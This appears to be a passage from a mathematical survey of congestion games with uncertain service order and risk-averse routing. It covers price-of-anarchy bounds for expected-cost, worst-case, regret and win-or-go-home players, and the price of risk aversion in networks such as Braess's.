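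With two players and two machines, the players do best by taking one machine each, and each player's cost is then one unit of waiting time plus t. But if the machines are free, a player never loses by sending a copy to both. When both players do this, the expected wait rises to 5/4, and neither player gains by withdrawing a copy.

Penn and colleagues proved that a pure equilibrium always exists and gave a fast algorithm for finding one. They also proved that the game has no potential function when there are more than two players or more than two machines. The value of a second machine to a player depends on how busy the first one is, so a player's cost is not a sum of separate costs for each machine. In the model of Piliouras and colleagues, players need every resource in their strategy and their cost is the sum of the resources' costs, so the game keeps a potential function when players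 minimize either their expected or their worst-case cost.

### Why the total cost equals the potential

Suppose x_e players have chosen resource e. The resource serves them one at a time in a uniformly random order, and the k-th player served incurs a cost of c_e(k). Each player knows what the others have chosen but not the order. A player's total cost is the sum of their costs on the resources in their strategy.

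The order decides who pays which cost, but it doesn't change the total. Bilò and Vinci give the example of hotel guests who share one horse. Rides start at 9:00 and take 40 minutes, and the way back takes another 10. If three guests ride, one is back at 9:50, one at 10:30 and one at 11:10, whoever goes first. In the same way, on any resource one player pays c_e(1), another pays c_e(2), and so on up to c_e(x_e). The social cost of an outcome s is therefore

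Σ [c_e(1) + c_e(2) + ... + c_e(x_e)] = Φ(s), summed over all resources e.

This is Rosenthal's potential, which here is the sum of what the players actually pay.

The identity holds for any cost functions and any rule for choosing the order, random or not, but it requires jobs of equal size. If one job takes 1 minute and another takes 10, the waits add up to 12 minutes when the short job goes first and 21 when the long one does.

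The total cost doesn't depend on what players expect, so the best possible outcome is the same for every attitude to risk. Attitudes affect the total only through the choices players make. For a given game, comparing two prices of anarchy therefore means comparing the total costs of two equilibria.

### Four ways to choose under uncertainty

How should a player compare strategies when the cost of each depends on an unknown place in the queue? Decision theory offers several rules, and they can disagree. Suppose a player must choose among three servers:

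- Server A takes 10 minutes per job and already has four jobs, so the player's wait would be 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 minutes.
- Server B takes 18 minutes per job and has one job, so the wait would be 18 or 36 minutes.
- Server C returns every job after exactly 28 minutes.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 30 | 27 | 28 | B |
| Lowest worst-case cost (Wald) | 50 | 36 | 28 | C |
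| Lowest worst-case regret (Savage) | 32 | 26 | 18 | C |
| Best chance of finishing within 15 minutes | 1/5 | 0 | 0 | A |

A player who follows the first rule is risk-neutral. The second rule, the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax principle, is to pick the choice whose worst case is least bad. In the random-order game, a Wald player assumes that they will come last on every resource.

The third rule, from another statistician, Leonard Savage, picks the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost, given how things turned out. The greatest regret with server A is 50 − 18 = 32 minutes, when the player comes last there and would have come first on B.

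The last row is an example of a "win-or-go-home" rule. The player cares only about the chance of keeping the cost within a target, so missing it by a minute is as bad as missing it by an hour. If the target is the lowest possible cost, the player meets it only by being first in the queue.

Unlike the other rules, regret can make a player's preference between two servers depend on whether a third is available. If server A closes, the greatest regret is 36 − 28 = 8 minutes for B and 28 − 18 = 10 for C, so the player prefers B. When A is available, the player prefers C, even though they would not choose A. This dependence makes regret harder to fit into a congestion game. *Congestion Games with Distance-Based Strict Uncertainty* (2014) found a similar difference between rules in a game where drivers are unsure how many others are on each route. Drivers who minimize their worst-case cost still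 play a modified congestion game, while those who minimize their worst-case regret in general do not.

With only two strategies to choose from and affine costs, however, minimizing regret is the same as minimizing expected cost. Let a player choose between resource e, where they would be one of x users, and resource f, where they would be one of z. The greatest regret is c_e(x) − c_f(1) for choosing e and c_f(z) − c_e(1) for choosing f. The player therefore prefers e when

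c_e(1) + c_e(x) < c_f(1) + c_f(z).

For an affine cost, the average cost over all places is halfway between the costs of the first and last places, so each side of the inequality is twice an expected cost. The same calculation works for strategies with several resources.

### Players who expect the worst

Wald players assume they will pay c_e(x_e), the cost of the last place, on each resource. Every user pays this cost in the ordinary game, so Wald players make the same choices as ordinary players, and the two games have the same equilibria. The social cost, however, is now Φ. The price of anarchy is therefore the stretch, the largest ratio of Φ at an equilibrium to the minimum of Φ, which is 2 for affine costs.

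In the three-player game from the 5/2 bound, random service lowers the total cost of the bad equilibrium from 15 to 12, while the optimum still costs 6. The ratio falls from 5/2 to 2 even though the players make the same choices. The total falls because the first of the two users of each h resource no longer waits for the second.

The best equilibrium of Wald players is optimal. An outcome that minimizes the potential is an equilibrium, and for Wald players it also minimizes the social cost, so the price of stability is 1. This holds for all non-decreasing costs, not only affine ones.

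Pessimists behave well because they take full account of the delay they cause. When a player joins a resource that has x users, the total cost rises by c_e(x + 1), because the queue now has one more place at the end. A Wald player counts exactly this amount, because they assume they will get the last place. The newcomer may land in the middle and have a lower cost, but the rest of the increase then falls on those who move back a place. Any move that lowers a Wald player's worst-case cost therefore lowers the total by the same amount.

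Wald players can still reach an equilibrium that is not optimal. In the bad outcome of the three-player game, no single player can lower the total cost by switching, but all three together could halve it. This cannot happen in a nonatomic game, where each player is negligible. Every equilibrium there minimizes the potential, so Wald players always reach the optimum and their price of anarchy is 1.

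By this identity, every result about the stretch also applies to pessimistic (Wald) players in a queue served in random order. For polynomial costs, their price of anarchy rises from 6 at degree two to 571 at degree five, and fixed costs lower it sharply. If all players choose one resource each from the same list, the price of anarchy is 1.

Results about computing a low potential also apply to total cost. The hardness results of Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues therefore limit how closely a fast algorithm can approach the lowest total cost when a planner can assign every player to a strategy.

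### Risk-neutral players and the value 5/3

A player who shares a resource with x − 1 others is equally likely to take any of the x places. With cost c(x) = x, the expected cost is

(1 + 2 + ... + x)/x = (x + 1)/2.

With c_e(x) = a_e·x + b_e, a player's expected cost on a resource with x users is a_e(x + 1)/2 + b_e. The planner's total for that resource is x times this amount, so players and planner again count the same costs. A random-order game with risk-neutral players is therefore an ordinary affine congestion game. Each cost function has slope a_e/2 and fixed part a_e/2 + b_e, which is never smaller than the slope. Large fixed costs lower the price of anarchy, so it should be below 5/2.

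The proof follows the one for 5/2, except that a player who joins a resource with x_e users now expects to pay a_e(x_e + 2)/2 + b_e. The required inequality for whole numbers x, y ≥ 0 becomes

y(x + 2) ≤ (5/4)·y(y + 1) + (1/4)·x(x + 1).

Multiplying by 4 and moving everything to one side gives x² + x − 4xy + 5y² − 3y ≥ 0. For y = 0 this is clear. For y = 1 the left side is (x − 1)(x − 2), which is never negative for an integer x. For y ≥ 2 the discriminant of the quadratic in x is −4y² + 4y + 1, which is negative, so the left side is positive. So the game is smooth with λ = 5/4 and μ = 1/4, and the price of anarchy is at most (5/4)/(3/4) = 5/3.

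Halving the cost of each h resource in the three-player game, so that the k-th user's cost is k/2, gives a game that reaches 5/3. When everyone plays long, each player's expected cost is 1 on the g resource and 3/4 on each of two h resources, or 2.5 in total. A player who switched to the short strategy would be one of two users on a g resource, with an expected cost of 1.5, and one of three on an h resource, with an expected cost of 1. The total is again 2.5, so nobody gains by switching. In the optimum everyone plays short, and each player's cost is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5.

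Each player in this example has exactly two strategies and the costs are affine. Players who minimize their worst-case regret therefore have the same bad equilibrium, with a ratio of 5/3.

The ratios can also come arbitrarily close to 5/3 and 2 when all players choose from the same strategies. Piliouras and colleagues constructed such games with linear costs, and Kleer and Schäfer later did the same for road networks in which everyone travels from the same origin to the same destination.

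Unlike Wald players, risk-neutral players may have no optimal equilibrium. Suppose 99 jobs can go either to a fast server, which completes one job per minute, or to a slow service, which returns each job after 50 minutes however many it receives. If all 99 owners choose the fast server, the average wait is (99 + 1)/2 = 50 minutes, so none of them gains by switching. Their waits total 4,950 minutes. Sending 49 of the jobs to the slow service would reduce the total to 3,725 minutes, with 1,275 for the 50 jobs on the fast server and 2,450 for the other 49.

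The ratio is 1.33. If the slow service takes a few seconds longer, putting every job on the fast server is the only equilibrium, so the best equilibrium is as bad as the worst. Wald players would do better here, because the owner of a job on the fast server fears a wait of 99 minutes and moves away. Others follow until about half the jobs have moved, which is optimal.

For affine costs in general, the price of stability of risk-neutral players is 1 + 1/√5, or about 1.447. Kleer and Schäfer reached this value with a more elaborate game, which adds a second group of players who can use only the crowded resource. This group is 0.618 times as large as the group with a choice. In the only equilibrium, the players with a choice also use the crowded resource.

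### Attitudes that make the ratio unbounded

The bounds of 5/3 and 2 both rely on players responding to congestion. Expected and worst-case costs rise with every additional user, so a crowded resource eventually drives players away. Under a win-or-go-home rule, crowding can fail to drive them away.

Suppose that 100 players share access to a server that completes one job per minute, and that each also has a private server that takes 1.01 minutes. The players care only about finishing within one minute. A player on the shared server must be served first to do so, which has a probability of 1/100 if all 100 use it. A private server always takes too long. All 100 players therefore choose the shared server, and their waits add up to 5,050 minutes. If one player used the shared server and the others used their own, the total would be 100.99 minutes.

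The ratio is about 50 and grows without limit as the number of players increases. Crowding reduces each player's chance of winning, but the alternative offers no chance. Optimists who assume they will be first would make the same choice, because to them the shared server always appears to take one minute, however many others are on it.

Too much caution can have a similar effect. Suppose two players can each use a shared server that takes 100 minutes per job or a private service that takes 2,600 minutes for certain, and each minimizes the mean plus the variance of their wait. If both use the server, each waits 100 or 200 minutes, with a mean of 150 and a variance of 2,500, which adds up to 2,650. Each would therefore rather use the private service than share. In equilibrium, one player uses the server and the other uses the private service, for a total of 2,700 minutes, compared with 300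 if they shared the server.

If the shared server takes 1,000 minutes per job, the variance is 250,000, and a player would accept a guaranteed wait of up to 251,500 minutes to avoid that server. The variance grows with the square of the waiting time while the total cost grows in proportion to it, so the ratio again has no limit. A Wald player never overreacts this much, because their perceived cost is at most the highest cost that could occur, which for affine costs is less than twice the average.

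### When players know their place

Bilò and Vinci's results suggest that players would not choose better if they knew the order of service. They divide the players into p priority classes. Each resource serves all members of a higher class before those of a lower one, and the order within a class is random. With one class, this is the random-order game with risk-neutral players. With as many classes as players, everyone can predict their place exactly.

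For affine costs, the price of anarchy rises with the number of classes:

| Priority classes | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 2.80 |
| 10 | 3.39 |
| 50 | 3.95 |
| No limit | 4 |

Priority changes what players take into account, but not the total cost of any given outcome, since someone is still first and someone last. Suppose that a gold-card holder can use a common server, where the first job finishes after one minute and the second after two, or a private one that takes 1.01 minutes. A silver-card holder can use only the common server. The gold-card holder chooses the common server because they are sure to go first, and the two waits add up to three minutes. If they had used the private server, the total would have been 2.01. Without the cards, the gold-card holder would expect to wait 1.5 minutes on the common server and would choose the private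 one.

With two or more classes, the values in the table hold for both atomic and nonatomic games, and for both the best and the worst equilibrium. With a single class, the nonatomic price of anarchy is only 4/3.

Priority can improve the equilibrium if users pay the right fee for it. In *Selfish routing games with priority lanes* (2026), users of a road network can pay a fee on each road to travel ahead of those who don't. If the fee equals the delay that a priority user causes others, the equilibrium traffic is optimal and the price of anarchy is 1. In the example of the two cards, the gold-card holder goes first and delays the silver-card holder by one minute. A fee worth one minute would raise the gold-card holder's cost on the common server to two minutes, so they would choose the private one.

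### Judging the system by its longest wait

*The efficiency of Nash equilibria in the load balancing game* (2020) analyses random service when the planner wants to minimise the highest cost to any player rather than the total cost. Each player chooses a single facility with a linear cost, and a scheduler puts the players in random order. The paper covers four decision rules, including expected cost, minimax regret and win-or-go-home. It gives nearly tight upper bounds on the price of anarchy for expected cost and for win-or-go-home, and again finds that the loss of efficiency depends heavily on the players' attitude to risk.

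As with the total, the order of service does not affect this objective, because the highest cost on a facility is always that of the last place. The planner therefore has the same problem as in ordinary load balancing. Some equilibrium of the load balancing game is always optimal, but under random service even the best equilibrium may not be optimal.

An example with two jobs shows why. One server takes 10 minutes per job and the other takes 16. If both risk-neutral owners choose the faster server, each expects to wait 15 minutes and neither wants to switch, though one of them will wait 20. With one job on each server, the longest wait would be 16 minutes, but the owner on the slower server would switch to the faster one, where the expected wait is 15. The only equilibrium is therefore 25 percent worse than the optimum. Wald players would split up, since each would compare a worst case of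 20 minutes with 16.

### Does the worst case rank attitudes?

A system does not always work better when its users are risk-neutral than when they are pessimistic, even though the price of anarchy is 5/3 for risk-neutral users and 2 for pessimists. In the example with 99 jobs, pessimists reach the optimum and risk-neutral players miss it by a third. Risk-neutral players do better in the three-player game with all costs equal to the load. Pessimists can remain stuck there at twice the optimal cost, but a risk-neutral player in the same outcome has an expected cost of 4 and would switch to a strategy with an expected cost of 3.5. The only equilibrium for risk-neutral players is therefore the optimum.

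Varying the cost of the h resources shows where the two values come from. Let the k-th user of each h resource incur a cost of t·k, where t is between 0 and 1. The total cost is 3 + 9t if everyone plays long, while the optimum is 3 + 3t. The ratio between them rises with t and is the same for both attitudes as long as everyone keeps playing long. Risk-neutral players do so up to t = 1/2, where the ratio is 5/3, and Wald players up to t = 1, where it is 2. The difference between the two prices of anarchy therefore reflects how bad this outcome can become before someone leaves it, and is little guide to an average game.

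The ranking also reverses under other measures. Pessimists do better in the best equilibrium, with 1 against 1.447, and when players are individually negligible, they do better even in the worst case, with 1 against 4/3. These last figures are probably more relevant to a large computing service in which no single job matters much.

Even for a single attitude to risk, the worst case can be a poor guide to ordinary performance. Doncel, Ayesta and colleagues studied a different load-balancing game, in which several dispatchers send jobs to two classes of servers. They found that the price of anarchy was overly pessimistic for most instances and that, contrary to what many had believed, inefficiency was not generally greatest in heavy traffic. Nobody appears to have made a similar comparison across instances for the random-order game. An unbounded ratio is more informative because it shows that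 a way of choosing can fail badly even with simple costs.

All these values are for games in which every player has the same attitude to risk, although real people's attitudes differ. Kleer and Schäfer's bounds also cover players who weigh the expected and the worst-case cost against each other, with values between 5/3 and 2, but everyone must use the same weights.

With affine costs, a game with both risk-neutral and Wald players still has a pure equilibrium. Twice the expected cost of a resource is c_e(x_e) + c_e(1), so a risk-neutral player chooses like a Wald player with an additional fixed cost of c_e(1) on each resource. Adding these fixed costs to Φ gives a function that decreases with every improving move. But the proofs of the bounds 5/3 and 2 do not carry over to such games, because each assumes that all players follow the same rule.

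A small minority of players can greatly affect the outcome. Suppose the three-player game with all costs equal to the load has one risk-neutral player and two pessimists, and starts from the bad outcome. The risk-neutral player switches to their short strategy. Each pessimist can then reduce their worst-case cost by switching too, one from 5 to 3 and the other from 6 to 4. Whichever switches first, the other follows, and the total cost falls from 12 to the optimal 6. *Playing the Wrong Game*, by Meir and Parkes, studies diverse populations in nonatomic routing games, where biases such as risk aversion can leave society as a whole better or worse off.

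## Drivers who avoid variable travel times: the price of risk aversion, 2010 to 2019

In the random-order game, players are unsure only of their place in the queue. Drivers also face accidents, bad weather and roadworks, and many respond by taking a slower but more reliable road. If enough drivers do this, the reliable road fills up and the average journey takes longer.

Most research on this effect uses nonatomic games, in which each driver is negligible. If a share x of the traffic uses a road, the travel time there is random, with mean ℓ(x) and variance v(x). Travel times on different roads are independent. Each driver picks the route with the lowest mean travel time plus γ times either the variance or the standard deviation, depending on the model. The number γ ≥ 0 measures risk aversion, and drivers with γ = 0 are risk-neutral.

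Ordóñez and Stier-Moses proposed an early model of this kind in 2010. To each route's expected time, it adds a penalty that depends on how far the time can deviate but not on traffic. *A Mean-Risk Model for the Stochastic Traffic Assignment Problem* (Nikolova and Stier-Moses, 2011) instead bases the penalty on the standard deviation and lets it change with traffic.

### Variances add up along a route, standard deviations do not

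Suppose a trip consists of two roads whose travel times are independent and have standard deviations of 3 and 4 minutes. The variances are 9 and 16, so the whole trip has a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5 minutes. This is less than 7, the sum of the two standard deviations, because a delay on one road is sometimes offset by a quick run on the other.

For a driver who judges a trip by its mean time plus one standard deviation, the best route to a halfway point can depend on the road that follows. Suppose road A always takes 10 minutes, and road B takes 8 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 3. The driver counts 10 for A and 11 for B, and prefers A. If the trip continues on a road with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and its delays are independent of those on B, the standard deviation by way of B is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The total is then 10 + 10 + 4 = 24 by way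 of A and 8 + 10 + 5 = 23 by way of B, so the driver prefers B.

This cannot happen with variances. At γ = 0.3, road A counts as 10 and road B as 10.7, and the second road adds 14.8 to both.

The standard deviation is easier to interpret than the variance because it is in minutes. If travel times follow a normal distribution, the driver arrives within the mean plus 1.64 standard deviations on 95 percent of days. Variance is in squared minutes, so γ has to be expressed per minute. A driver who uses variance can also reject a route that is always faster, as the players who minimized mean plus variance did in the random-order game.

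Nikolova and Stier-Moses point out that the standard deviation can lead to such choices too, though not when travel times are normally distributed. They add that the choice may be sensible. For example, an intercity bus with nowhere to park if it arrives early may do better on a slower route with a predictable arrival time.

### Equilibria under the two measures

A mean-variance driver acts as if each road had the deterministic cost ℓ(x) + γv(x), so the game is an ordinary nonatomic congestion game. If these costs do not fall as traffic rises, an equilibrium exists and minimizes a potential, and standard shortest-path methods find a driver's best route.

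For standard deviations, the answer depends on whether variability changes with traffic. Nikolova and Stier-Moses established the following:

| | Fixed standard deviations | Standard deviations that depend on load |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible players | An equilibrium exists and minimizes a potential | An equilibrium exists, but there may be no potential |
| Finitely many players | A pure equilibrium and a potential exist | There may be no pure equilibrium |

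In the first column, each route's risk penalty is constant. With finitely many players, we can add the penalty of each player's route to Rosenthal's potential. When one player switches routes, this sum changes by exactly the amount that player gains or loses.

A game with two drivers shows what can go wrong in the second column. Each driver can take a direct road, which always takes 4.8 minutes, or a shared road followed by either a variable exit or a steady one. With x users, the shared road's travel time has mean x and standard deviation x/√2. (The paper gives √2·x, which does not match its table of costs.) The variable exit has mean x and standard deviation 1, and the steady exit takes exactly x + 0.4. Both drivers have γ = 1.

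| Driver's route | Other driver on the direct road | Other driver on the variable exit | Other driver on the steady exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct road | 4.80 | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| Variable exit | 3.22 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Steady exit | 3.11 | 4.81 | 5.81 |

If one driver is on the direct road, the second does best on the steady exit. The first driver then prefers the variable exit, where the cost is 4.73. This move raises the second driver's cost to 4.81, so the second driver moves to the direct road. The first driver then switches to the steady exit, and the cycle starts again.

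An exit's variability matters less when the shared road is already unpredictable. The variable exit adds 0.52 minutes to the standard deviation of a driver's travel time when the driver has the shared road to themselves, but only 0.32 minutes when both drivers use it. The 0.4 minutes it saves on an empty exit lies between these two figures.

Even with negligible drivers, the load on each road may not reveal whether an outcome is an equilibrium. Suppose everyone must first take road 1 or 2 and then road 3 or 4, with these fixed values:

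| Road | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 11 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 |

At γ = 1, three of the four routes cost 23, but road 2 followed by road 4 costs 20 + √11, or about 23.3. If half the drivers take road 1 and then road 4, and the rest take road 2 and then road 3, nobody gains by switching. If half instead take road 1 and then road 3, and the rest take road 2 and then road 4, each road carries as many drivers as before, but those on roads 2 and 4 would switch.

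Finding a single driver's best route is also harder when risk is measured by the standard deviation of travel time. The fastest known algorithm took about n^(log n) steps for a network with n junctions, which is more than polynomial but less than exponential. In 2018 nobody knew whether a polynomial-time algorithm existed.

### Separating risk aversion from selfishness

The price of anarchy of risk-averse drivers combines the effects of selfish routing and risk aversion, because their equilibrium may be worse than the optimum even without uncertainty. Nikolova and Stier-Moses (2014), in *The Burden of Risk Aversion in Mean-Risk Selfish Routing*, therefore compared two equilibria of the same network. Let x be the loads when all drivers have the same risk aversion γ, and y the loads when all are risk-neutral. The price of risk aversion is the largest possible value of C(x)/C(y), where C is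 the total expected travel time.

The ratio can be arbitrarily large unless variability is bounded. Nikolova and Stier-Moses assumed that on every road, at the loads x, the variance is at most κ times the mean. κ is in minutes and γ is per minute, so γκ has no unit. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for mean-variance drivers who share one origin and one destination.

A two-road example shows how γκ enters the ratio. The first road has mean travel time 1 and variance κ, so risk-averse drivers count it as 1 + γκ. The second takes exactly (1 + γκ)x when a share x of the drivers uses it, so it never takes more than 1 + γκ. Risk-neutral drivers divide until both roads take 1 on average. Risk-averse drivers all choose the second road, so the ratio of their average travel time to that of risk-neutral drivers is 1 + γκ.

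For example, suppose the variable road takes 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Its variance is 100, so κ = 100/20 = 5 minutes. With γ = 0.1 per minute, γκ is 0.5, and risk-averse drivers treat the road as if it took 30 minutes. The certain road takes 30x minutes when a fraction x of the traffic uses it. If drivers are risk-neutral, two thirds of them take the certain road and everyone needs 20 minutes on average, whereas risk-averse drivers all take the certain road and need 30 minutes.

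At the optimum, only a third of the traffic would take the certain road, and the average trip would take 16.7 minutes. Risk-averse drivers therefore take 1.8 times as long as they would at the optimum. Selfishness accounts for a factor of 1.2 and risk aversion for a factor of 1.5.

The ratio can also fall below 1, as it does when cautious drivers spread out over Pigou's two roads, but the price of risk aversion measures only the worst case.

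### How one more road doubles the loss

The outcome can be worse in the Braess network, a layout with four junctions named after the mathematician Dietrich Braess. Two routes connect the origin to the destination, one through a northern junction and the other through a southern junction. Each route has a variable road like the one above, with mean 20 and variance 100, and a congestible road with no random variation. The congestible road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. A link from the northern junction to the southern junction always takes 20 minutes.

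Suppose each congestible road takes no time until half the drivers use it, after which the time rises to 10 minutes when everyone does. Risk-neutral drivers split evenly between the northern and southern routes and need 20 minutes on average. Risk-averse drivers with γ = 0.1 would count such a trip as 30 minutes, so they start to use the two congestible roads and the link, which together would take only 20. In equilibrium they all take this route and need 10 + 20 + 10 = 40 minutes. Nobody gains by switching back, because either original route would now count as 10 + 30 = 40 minutes. The ratio of the risk-averse drivers' average travel time to that of the risk-neutral drivers is 40/20 = 2, which equals 1 + 2γκ.

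The following argument, which extends to every network, shows that this network can never do worse. A road is forward if it has no more traffic in the risk-averse equilibrium than in the risk-neutral one (x ≤ y), and backward if it has more (x > y). An alternating path leads from the origin to the destination, following forward roads in their own direction and backward roads in reverse. In the example, it takes the variable road to the south, goes back along the link and takes the variable road from the north.

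Such a path always exists. For any set of junctions that contains the origin but not the destination, the traffic leaving the set exceeds the traffic entering it by the total demand in both equilibria. If all roads out of the set were backward and all roads into it were forward, the risk-averse equilibrium would have more traffic leaving and no more entering, which is impossible. At least one road therefore extends the path to a junction outside the set. If we start with only the origin in the set and add one such junction at a time, we eventually reach the destination.

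Suppose the path consists of a forward segment A1, a backward segment B and a forward segment A2. Since risk-averse drivers use B, some of them travel along a route C, B, D, where C leads to B and D leads on from it. Write p for the cost that risk-averse drivers perceive on a segment. They could replace C and B with A1, or B and D with A2, and do not gain by it:

p(C) + p(B) ≤ p(A1) and p(B) + p(D) ≤ p(A2).

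Adding the two inequalities and moving one p(B) to the right gives

p(C) + p(B) + p(D) ≤ p(A1) + p(A2) − p(B).

The left side is every driver's perceived cost, so it is at least the average travel time. With total traffic of 1, this average equals C(x). Now write m for the mean time on a segment. Perceived cost lies between m and (1 + γκ)m, and hence

C(x) ≤ (1 + γκ)[m(A1) + m(A2)] − m(B), at the loads x.

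Replacing the loads x with y can only make the right side larger, because the forward roads have at least as much traffic under y and the backward roads have less.

It remains to compare these times with C(y). Some risk-neutral drivers use A1 and then continue along a segment D′. Others use A2, so it cannot be slower than B followed by D′. Therefore m(A1) + m(A2) − m(B) is at most m(A1) + m(D′), which is C(y). Each forward segment also belongs to a route that risk-neutral drivers use, so it takes at most C(y). Putting this together,

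C(x) ≤ C(y) + γκ[m(A1) + m(A2)] ≤ (1 + 2γκ)·C(y).

If the path has η forward segments, the same steps give a bound of 1 + ηγκ. The path visits each junction at most once, so in a network with n junctions, η is at most (n − 1)/2, rounded up. For even n, the bound is 1 + γκn/2.

Nikolova and Stier-Moses were surprised that the bound is linear in risk aversion, variability and network size, and that it holds however steeply travel times rise with traffic. Bounds on the ordinary price of anarchy usually depend on the cost functions and not on the network.

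The limit is lower for series-parallel networks, regardless of their size. Such a network starts as a single road, and each step replaces a road with two consecutive roads or two parallel ones. These are the networks that contain no Braess network. They always have an alternating path with only forward roads, so their price of risk aversion is exactly 1 + γκ.

Nikolova and Stier-Moses gave a second proof. It relies on the fact that, in these networks, the risk-neutral equilibrium makes the fastest route at least as slow on average as any other distribution of traffic does. Under the risk-averse equilibrium, some route therefore takes at most C(y) on average. Risk-averse drivers could switch to that route, so their perceived cost is at most (1 + γκ)C(y).

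### Networks that reach the bound

The 2014 paper left open whether the bound was tight for larger networks. Lianeas, Nikolova and Stier-Moses (2015) answered this in *Asymptotically tight bounds for inefficiency in risk-averse selfish routing* by nesting Braess networks, replacing each of the two variable roads with a smaller copy of the whole network. Each step doubles both the number of junctions and the loss.

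With eight junctions and the values used above, a risk-neutral driver still needs 20 minutes. The traffic divides equally among four routes, and the congestible roads take no time. Risk-averse drivers divide equally among three routes, each with one connecting link. The outer congestible roads carry two thirds of the traffic instead of half and take 20 minutes. The inner ones carry a third instead of a quarter and take 10 minutes.

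A driver on the middle route uses two outer roads and a link, at 20 minutes each. A driver on either of the other two routes uses one outer road and a link, at 20 minutes each, and two inner roads, at 10 minutes each. Everyone needs 60 minutes, which is three times the risk-neutral time. The ratio of 3 equals 1 + γκn/2.

The construction matches the upper bound whenever n is a power of 2. For other values of n, the two are within a factor of 2 of each other, and the journal version, *Risk-Averse Selfish Routing* (Lianeas, Nikolova and Stier-Moses, 2018), outlines a variant that would close the gap. Kleer and Schäfer showed that the ratio can grow exponentially with n if drivers have different origins and destinations.

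These examples require travel times that stay at zero up to a precise load and then rise steeply. They show that no better bound holds for all travel-time functions, but they do not predict what would happen in a city with thousands of junctions.

### Bounds that depend only on the travel-time functions

When travel times rise less abruptly, a different bound applies to networks of any size. Suppose the mean travel times satisfy the smoothness inequality y·ℓ(x) ≤ y·ℓ(y) + μ·x·ℓ(x), for which the ordinary price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 − μ). Then the price of risk aversion is at most

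(1 + γκ)/(1 − μ).

Meir and Parkes first derived this bound, and Lianeas and colleagues found a shorter proof. In equilibrium, risk-averse drivers use the routes with the lowest perceived cost. Holding all costs at their values for the loads x, redistributing the drivers to match y cannot lower the total:

Σ x(ℓ + γv) ≤ Σ y(ℓ + γv), summed over all roads.

On roads where x > y, the variance term on the right is no larger than the one on the left, so dropping both terms preserves the inequality. By smoothness, the remaining term on the right is at most y·ℓ(y) + μ·x·ℓ(x). On roads where x ≤ y, we can also drop the variance term on the left, and the right side is at most (1 + γκ)y·ℓ(x) ≤ (1 + γκ)y·ℓ(y). Summing over all roads gives C(x) ≤ (1 + γκ)C(y) + μC(x), and the bound follows.

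For affine travel times, 1/(1 − μ) is the familiar 4/3. For polynomials of degree two, three and four, it is 1.626, 1.896 and 2.151. The table shows the smaller of the two bounds when γκ = 0.5:

| Junctions | Any travel-time functions | Degree four | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 26 | 3.23 | 2 |

The entries are upper bounds, and the true worst case for affine travel times may be lower. In the 2014 paper's Braess network with affine travel times, the ratio at γκ = 0.5 is 2.5/1.5, or about 1.67.

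For small γκ, the second bound is too high. Its proof doesn't require y to be an equilibrium, so the bound also limits how far risk-averse drivers can be from the optimum. At γκ = 0, it gives the ordinary price of anarchy, although the price of risk aversion is then 1 by definition. Lianeas and colleagues used the nested networks to obtain a lower bound of 1 + γκ/(1 − μ) for μ = 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. At μ = 3/4, the lower bound is 1 + 4γκ and the upper bound is 4 + 4γκ, so the difference is unimportant only when γκ is large.

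### What is known for standard deviations

For drivers who use the standard deviation, κ is the largest ratio of standard deviation to mean on any road. All the lower bounds from the nested networks still apply, because no route in those networks has more than one variable road. A route's standard deviation is therefore that of its one variable road.

The upper bound is harder to prove because the alternating-path argument relies on comparing parts of routes, for instance C and B with A1. A driver who uses the standard deviation may prefer a route even though one part of it, taken alone, costs more than an alternative, as with roads A and B above. The inequality p(C) + p(B) ≤ p(A1) can therefore fail.

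Nikolova and Stier-Moses avoided this difficulty for series-parallel networks, where the value is again 1 + γκ, and for the Braess network, where it is 1 + 2γκ. The journal version extends the second result to networks whose alternating path has two forward segments and one backward road. The 2015 paper had stated that result for a wider class of networks, but a referee found a problem in one of the proofs for standard deviations, and the journal version omits that class. In 2018, it was still unknown whether an upper bound of the form 1 + ηγκ holds in general, or whether there is an upper bound that depends only on the travel-time functions.

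### Finitely many players who want a guarantee

In *Stochastic Congestion Games with Risk-Averse Players* (2013), Angelidakis, Fotakis and Lianeas studied atomic games in which players choose among parallel roads and each wants to be sure of arriving within a certain time. A player with confidence level δ, which is at least 1/2, judges a road by the shortest time within which they can travel it with probability δ.

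In one version of the game, the roads are reliable but each player takes part only with some probability. If all players have the same probability and the same confidence level, the game is equivalent to an ordinary congestion game. If only their confidence levels differ, a pure equilibrium still exists, but players who keep making improving moves may never reach it. Angelidakis and colleagues constructed an example with 57 players on three roads in which three of the players keep switching roads in a repeating cycle.

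If players differ only in their probability of taking part, a simple procedure finds an equilibrium. It adds players in order, from most to least likely to take part, and puts each on the road that is currently best for them. Of two players on the same road, the one less likely to take part faces a greater risk of congestion from the other, who is more likely to be there. The last player added to a road therefore perceives the highest cost on it, and since even that player found it the best available, the others have no reason to leave.

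With linear costs, the price of anarchy of this game grows in proportion to the number of players. Suppose 100 drivers each travel on one day in 100 and insist on complete certainty (δ = 1). A fast road takes x minutes when x drivers use it, and each of 50 slow roads takes 50x minutes. In one equilibrium, 50 drivers choose the fast road and the other 50 each choose a different slow road. A driver on a slow road allows 50 minutes and would have to allow 51 after switching to the fast road, in case all 51 drivers there travelled on the same day.

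On average, one of the 100 drivers travels on a given day. The expected total travel time per day is 25.7 minutes, and it would be 2 minutes if every driver chose the fast road.

In the other version, everyone takes part, but each road may fail and become slower. The price of anarchy then has no limit, even with a single driver. Suppose one road takes one minute but fails on one day in 1,000, when it takes 1,000 minutes, and another always takes 999 minutes. A driver who insists on certainty chooses the second, although the first takes about 2 minutes on average.

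### Drivers with different attitudes

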